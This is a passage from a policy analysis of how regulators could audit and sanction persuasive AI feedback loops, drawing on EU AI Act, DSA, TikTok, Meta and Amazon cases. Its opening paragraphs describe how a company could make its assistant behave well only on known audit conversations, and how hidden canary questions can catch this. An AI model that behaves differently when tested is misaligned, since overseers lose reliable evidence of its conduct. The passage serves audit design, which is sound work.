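Godinot and colleagues calculated this for several datasets, assuming a company wants to hide half of its unfairness. In one case, which compared racial groups in court data on defendants, the company had to alter 39 of 1,389 answers in an ordinary audit. With the hidden questions, it had to alter 156 of 2,778, which doubled the altered share from 2.8% to 5.6%. With 50 canaries, the auditor's chance of catching the company rose from 68% to 90%.

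The method roughly doubled the chance of detection in many other cases, but that chance sometimes remained low. In a test on hate speech, where one group was much smaller than the other, an audit with 50 canaries caught the company only 2.8% of the time, compared with 1.5% for an ordinary audit. Audits of feedback loops could have the same problem, because the customers most at risk may also be a small minority. Auditors would need to include many more of them than a random sample would contain.

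This method is also harder to apply to conversations than to loan decisions. The company has to answer a fixed list of questions in advance, but in a real conversation the customer's next message depends on the assistant's last reply. Auditors could use unfinished conversations as the questions. Each would stop just after the customer hesitated or agreed, and the company would have to supply the assistant's next reply. That would test a single step of the fast loop, but not whether the assistant keeps pushing over ten turns.

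The company also knows the full list, so it could make the assistant behave well only in the conversations on it. Canaries from the public product would help expose this, because replies to ordinary customers would differ from those the company supplied. For the same reason, a regulator with full access to a company's systems should still keep some ordinary-looking accounts.

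## Who would enforce the ban and what they would have to prove

A regulator that finds a forbidden loop in an audit still has to bring a case and win it. The closest existing cases concern video feeds and a subscription page, but they show how long such cases take and which evidence has worked.

### Authorities and fines

In the EU, national market surveillance authorities enforce most of the AI Act, including Article 5. These are the kind of bodies that check the safety of toys and kettles. The Act gives the Commission's AI Office the same powers over a system whose provider also built the general-purpose model it runs on. A manipulation case about ChatGPT could therefore go to the AI Office, while a national authority would handle a shopping assistant built on another company's model.

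The maximum fine for a prohibited practice is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Bureau of AI's *EU AI Act Fines*. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, gives the same maximum for the ban on AI-made sexual images that began to apply on 2 December. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two figures, so a start-up with a turnover of €2 million could pay at most €140,000.

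The Commission has also had separate powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate them, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit that evaluates the models had 36 staff a few days before those powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

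Under the DSA, the Commission supervises the largest platforms and can fine them up to 6% of worldwide turnover. The DFA package would give it similar powers in consumer law, which national authorities now enforce. This is a large part of why the Commission proposed a regulation instead of another directive. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the Commission can enforce only rules that apply directly, and a directive applies through 27 national laws. The Commission could investigate "widespread infringements with a Union dimension" and fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover. In coordinated cross-border cases that national authorities handle, each country's maximum fine would have to be at least 4% of the company's turnover in the countries concerned. Any breach of the digital-fairness chapter would automatically count as unfair, so the regulator would not have to argue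 unfairness separately.

Under current EU law, an infringement has a "Union dimension" only if it affects at least two-thirds of member states, which together have at least two-thirds of the EU's population. If the new rules keep that threshold, German and Austrian authorities would remain responsible for a shopping assistant that sells only in those two countries.

A high ceiling deters companies only if they expect to get caught. Suppose invented shortages bring a company an extra $8 million, and it has a one-in-ten chance of paying a fine. To make the tactic unprofitable on average, the fine must satisfy

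0.1 × fine > $8 million, so fine > $80 million

Under a 6% cap, a regulator could impose that fine only on a company with worldwide turnover above about $1.3 billion. For a smaller company, better detection or an order to refund customers would matter more than raising the cap.

### The record so far

| Case | Began | Latest step | Time between them | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok, addictive design (DSA) | February 2024 | Preliminary findings, 6 February 2026 | 2 years | No final decision |
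| TikTok, "rabbit holes" (DSA) | February 2024 | Preliminary findings, 6 November 2026 | 2 years 9 months | No final decision |
| Meta, addictive design (DSA) | 16 May 2024 | Preliminary findings, 10 July 2026 | 2 years 2 months | No final decision |
| Amazon, Prime enrolment (US law) | June 2023 | Settlement, September 2025 | 2 years 3 months | $2.5 billion and redesigned pages |
| AI Act, manipulation bans | Bans apply from February 2025 | None | – | No publicly known case |

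### TikTok and Meta

Preliminary findings are formal accusations, which a company can answer before the Commission decides. The first set against TikTok followed an investigation into infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the personalised feed. Scottish Legal News' *EU investigation concludes TikTok is too addictive* dates that investigation to February 2024. The findings against Instagram and Facebook cover the same four features.

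The DSA does not forbid these features, so the Commission does not accuse either company simply of running them. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, explains that the latest TikTok case rests on Articles 34 and 35, which require the largest platforms to assess the risks of their design and take effective measures against them. The Commission therefore has to prove that TikTok managed these risks poorly, but not that any particular teenager became ill. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), TikTok disregarded how long minors use the app at night and how often people open it, and its screen-time tools are easy to dismiss.

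The evidence came largely from the companies. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) lists Meta's risk assessments, internal data and answers to requests for information, as well as scientific research and interviews with experts on subjects such as behavioural addiction. The Commission wants Meta to switch off autoplay and infinite scroll by default and to make its recommendations less dependent on engagement.

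The November findings against TikTok come closest to a case against a feedback loop. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the more someone interacts with a type of video, the more of it the feed recommends. In control terms, this is positive feedback. The Commission considers it harmful when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. Martin (2026) reported in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that officials knew of no regulator anywhere that had taken such action before.

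The officials had deliberately chosen videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, so the case concerns repetition rather than the content of any one clip. They analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and specialists in system design, and they had internal documents. They said they "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm". They also found that refreshing the TikTok feed helps only briefly and that tapping "not interested" stops working after a while.

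This is encouraging for enforcing a loop ban with outside tests and internal documents. But the Commission keeps its testing methods secret so that platforms can't game them, and TikTok, which calls the findings "fundamentally inaccurate", has yet to contest the evidence in full (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*). A rabbit hole of diet videos is also easier to recognise than a persuasive conversation, because a chatbot may try to make the same sale a hundred times without repeating a sentence.

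The Commission's remedy goes further than its accusation. It wants TikTok to stop relying on viewing time, which would remove one of the main signals the feed uses, and to give more weight to what users explicitly say they want. The proposed KIDS Act would turn part of this into a general rule by forbidding platforms to rely solely on engagement signals when they recommend content to children. Because of the word "solely", a platform could easily get around the rule by adding one other signal and giving it little weight.

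TikTok may already hold better evidence of harm than the Commission could collect. Martin describes an internal review, first reported by Bloomberg, which found that TikTok had excluded a control group of about 10% of its users from design changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. The group included Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in February 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. Comparing that group with other users could show whether the changes protected people. A regulator that orders a similar holdout experiment must decide who goes without a safeguard, and for how long.

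### Delay and legal certainty

The Commission issued its final decision against X about seventeen months after its preliminary findings. In *Press-Release Governance* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), Julian Morgan uses that interval to predict that binding decisions against TikTok and Meta will not arrive before 2027. The same interval would put a decision on TikTok's rabbit holes in April 2028, more than four years after the investigation began, and TikTok could then appeal. A shopping assistant retrained every three weeks would go through about 70 versions during those four years.

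Morgan also doubts that the decisions would survive in court. An authority may punish a company only under a rule clear enough that the company could have known what it required. Articles 34 and 35 require platforms to reduce "systemic risks" but mention neither infinite scroll nor autoplay. The Commission could have issued guidelines on addictive design under the DSA, as it has on the protection of minors, and Morgan expects the lack of them to count against it. Morgan sees the findings mainly as a way to press Meta to offer binding commitments. The DSA allows the Commission to close a case by accepting such commitments, so it would not have to win the legal argument.

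The objection about legal certainty is strong against a fine but weaker against an order about future conduct, because by then the company knows what the Commission wants. Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*, supports the TikTok case but also calls for clear, binding rules. A statute that defined the forbidden loop would supply them, so the need for legal certainty is a reason to write a ban and also limits how vague the ban can be.

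### Amazon Prime

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, sued Amazon in June 2023, alleging that it had enrolled people in its Prime subscription without their consent and made it hard to cancel. The main statute in the case, the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, requires companies that sell subscriptions online to disclose the terms before they take a customer's billing details, get the customer's express informed consent and offer a simple way to cancel.

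The FTC could prove much of its case against Amazon from the pages themselves. By its count, a customer had to get through four pages, six clicks and fifteen options to cancel Prime. The rest of the evidence came from Amazon's documents, which showed that employees had named the cancellation process "Iliad", after Homer's epic about a long war. In one document, pushing subscriptions was called "a bit of a shady world". On 17 September 2025 the judge ruled that Amazon had broken the law by collecting billing details before disclosing Prime's terms. Amazon settled a week later, just after the trial began, without admitting wrongdoing. It agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds, and to give customers a clear button for declining Prime.

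Customers received refunds of at most $51 each, less than the $80 that the shopping assistant's customer overspent. American law let the FTC add up small losses across about 35 million people. Doing the same under Article 5 of the AI Act would be very difficult, given how the European Commission reads it.

The case also worked because everyone who signed up saw one of a small number of pages, and a judge could check the order in which they appeared. A chatbot that writes a new pitch for every customer has no such pages. Internal documents would be just as useful, though, and a statute on persuasive loops could also impose duties whose order a judge can check. For example, it could require the assistant to name its sponsor before its first recommendation and to stop promoting a product once the customer has refused it.

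### The manipulation ban in the AI Act

No authority appears to have publicly acted under Article 5(1)(a) or (b), although fines have been possible since 2 August 2025. The Act's first enforcement test concerns incidents at AI laboratories, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

Companies may be obeying the ban. But several EU member states missed the August 2025 deadline for naming their authorities, and a new authority would find it hard to prove every element of the manipulation bans. An authority with a limited budget has good reason to start with easier cases.

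### If the regulator must prove harm

Legislators can set the burden of proof in three main ways. The first leaves it with the regulator, who must show that the loop hurt people or was likely to. Plaintiffs can sometimes prove this when the injury is severe. In March 2026, in the first American trial over social media addiction, a jury found Meta and YouTube liable for addicting and harming a minor.

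The case against the shopping assistant would be much harder to prove. The regulator would need a large holdout experiment, which only the company can run. Even a clear effect might not count as significant harm, and the assistant would stay on the market if the evidence were inconclusive.

This protects useful products from regulators who have only a suspicion, which is its main merit. It also rewards companies for staying ignorant, because a company that never measures whether its customers regret their purchases creates no document that a regulator could use against it.

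### If the company must justify the loop

Under a second approach, the regulator would prove that a persuasive loop exists, and the company would then have to justify it. Consumer law already has milder versions of this rule. EU law lets courts make traders prove the factual claims in their advertisements, and the FTC expects advertisers to have evidence for a claim before they publish it.

For the shopping assistant, the burden of proof might shift to the company once a test with and without the sponsor's instructions showed that they made the assistant push harder when customers hesitated. The company could respond with evidence that customers knew who was paying, and that those who got the adaptive pitch had returned no more vacuum cleaners a month later than those who got a fixed one. A company that had never made that comparison would lose, so the rule gives companies a reason to make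 it.

The regulator would first have to prove that the loop pursued an objective the user did not choose. Without that requirement, even a company offering a maths tutor would have to justify its product. The law would also need to define an acceptable justification, because nearly every company with a satisfaction survey can show that its customers are satisfied. European human-rights law treats large fines as a form of punishment, so a company must have a realistic chance of rebutting the presumption against it.

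The DSA's risk rules fall between these two approaches. TikTok has to assess and reduce its own risks, but the Commission still has to prove that TikTok did this badly.

### If the company needs approval before release

In *From Bans to Recalls*, a policy brief for the Brookings Institution, Bernstein (2026) compares AI companions to drugs and medical devices and would put the burden of proof on companies before launch. A company would have to show that its companion stays within guardrails (on self-harm, for example), does not foster excessive use and does not displace human relationships. American regulators currently treat software as a medical device only if its maker intends a medical use. Bernstein would have them consider its effect on health instead.

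Bernstein considers recall the most urgent power because many AI companions are already on the market. An agency, which might be the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the FTC or a new body, could order a company to withdraw a companion until the company had made it safe. Most recalls of cars and medical devices are voluntary, and Bernstein argues that companies cooperate because the agency could force them to. Carmakers already carry out some recalls by sending a software fix to the vehicle, and a chatbot's maker could do the same. Companies would also have to report harmful effects and changes in use, such as how many hours people spend with a companion.

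She adds that proposed laws to keep AI companions away from children amount to recalls, because a redesigned product could return. She answers critics who see approval as a permanent barrier by saying that more than a third of drug applications first receive a letter listing deficiencies, and that most companies that resubmit eventually win approval.

The comparison works well for a companion that encourages self-harm, since its maker can fix the fault and keep the product. It is less convincing when a bill forbids any simulation of companionship with minors, because a companion without that feature is a different product and a recall would amount to a ban. It is also hard to tell whether her third test is met. The best trials of companion-like chatbots lasted about a month and found mixed effects on people's social lives, but any loss of friendships to chatbots could take years to appear.

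Bernstein says the children's bills would not cover a customer-service bot that explains phone plans, and they presumably would not cover a shopping assistant either. If a legislature extended her system to shopping assistants, a company would need evidence about customers before it had any customers. It could run a limited pilot, like a clinical trial, in which half the participants got a fixed pitch. If the company then retrained the model every three weeks, it would need about 17 approvals a year. The FDA has addressed a similar problem with medical AI by letting companies seek advance approval of a plan for future changes. For the shopping assistant, such a plan might allow retraining that corrects wrong product details but require a new application before completed sales could count as a reward.

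Recall would suit the assistant better than approval before release, because a company can restore an older model quickly, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update. A recall order would also have to cover the platform's stored notes, or the restored model would keep opening with the guarantee.

### Small developers

A shop with 3,000 customers cannot run a holdout experiment that needs about 50,000. Requiring companies to justify the loop or get approval would favour large companies, even if the small shop's assistant were harmless. Exempting small companies, as parts of the DSA do, would encourage manufacturers to run their assistants through small contractors to avoid this duty.

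Legislators could instead let small companies comply by following three rules. The assistant would have to name its sponsor, make at most one new argument after a refusal, and never be trained on completed sales. An inspector could check the first two from transcripts and the third from training records. A company that wanted its assistant to do more than these rules allow would have to produce the evidence.

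Whoever sets an AI system's objective should be responsible for how the system pursues it. When a sponsor, a platform and a model developer share the work, each could say that another holds the logs. If the law made the sponsor answerable for an assistant it had paid to promote its products, the sponsor would insist on a contract that gave it access to the logs.

A duty to keep logs would preserve the transcripts that prove what the assistant did, but the medium loop learns from those same transcripts. The law could require the company to store a random sample of them where the sales system can't read it, and to delete the sample after a fixed period.

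### Downloadable models

Anyone can run a downloadable model on their own computer, and the developer may never see a conversation. If a man sets up a companion on his laptop, its memory file is stored there too. The AI Act's exemption for open-source systems does not cover practices banned by Article 5. But people who use AI for purely personal purposes have no duties as deployers, so in this case there is no operator to investigate.

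Some of the danger also disappears, because the model has no sponsor's instructions unless someone has built them into the software, and the developer gets no stream of reactions to train on. The remaining danger comes from what the model learned before its release. Hackenburg and colleagues showed with their smaller model that a strongly persuasive model can run on a laptop.

A regulator can in some ways examine the training done before release more easily when a model can be downloaded than when it is offered only as a commercial service. It can run as many conversations as it likes, knowing that nobody has changed the model in response to the test, and compare the release with earlier versions. But it cannot recall the copies people already have, so a ban would have to apply to the developer's training and to businesses that later offer the model to customers, leaving private use out of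 reach.

### Foreign providers

EU rules already cover foreign companies that offer AI systems or sell to consumers in the EU, but a fine is hard to collect if the company has no assets there. Bernstein would rely on distributors such as Apple and Google, which could remove a companion that breaks the rules from their American app stores, wherever its maker is based. Governments can also put pressure on payment companies, as the United States did to limit online gambling. She concedes that neither method is perfect, but she aims to change the incentives of most companies that want American customers.

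These methods depend on the provider wanting something from the country, such as a place in an app store or a payment. A foreign vacuum cleaner manufacturer is fairly easy to reach, because its machines have to pass customs and usually have a local importer. But a foreign government could run a free chatbot on a website to change people's political beliefs without needing an app store or taking payments. A regulator could still test the chatbot, publish the results and ask internet providers to block the site, but it would probably never see the chatbot's instructions.
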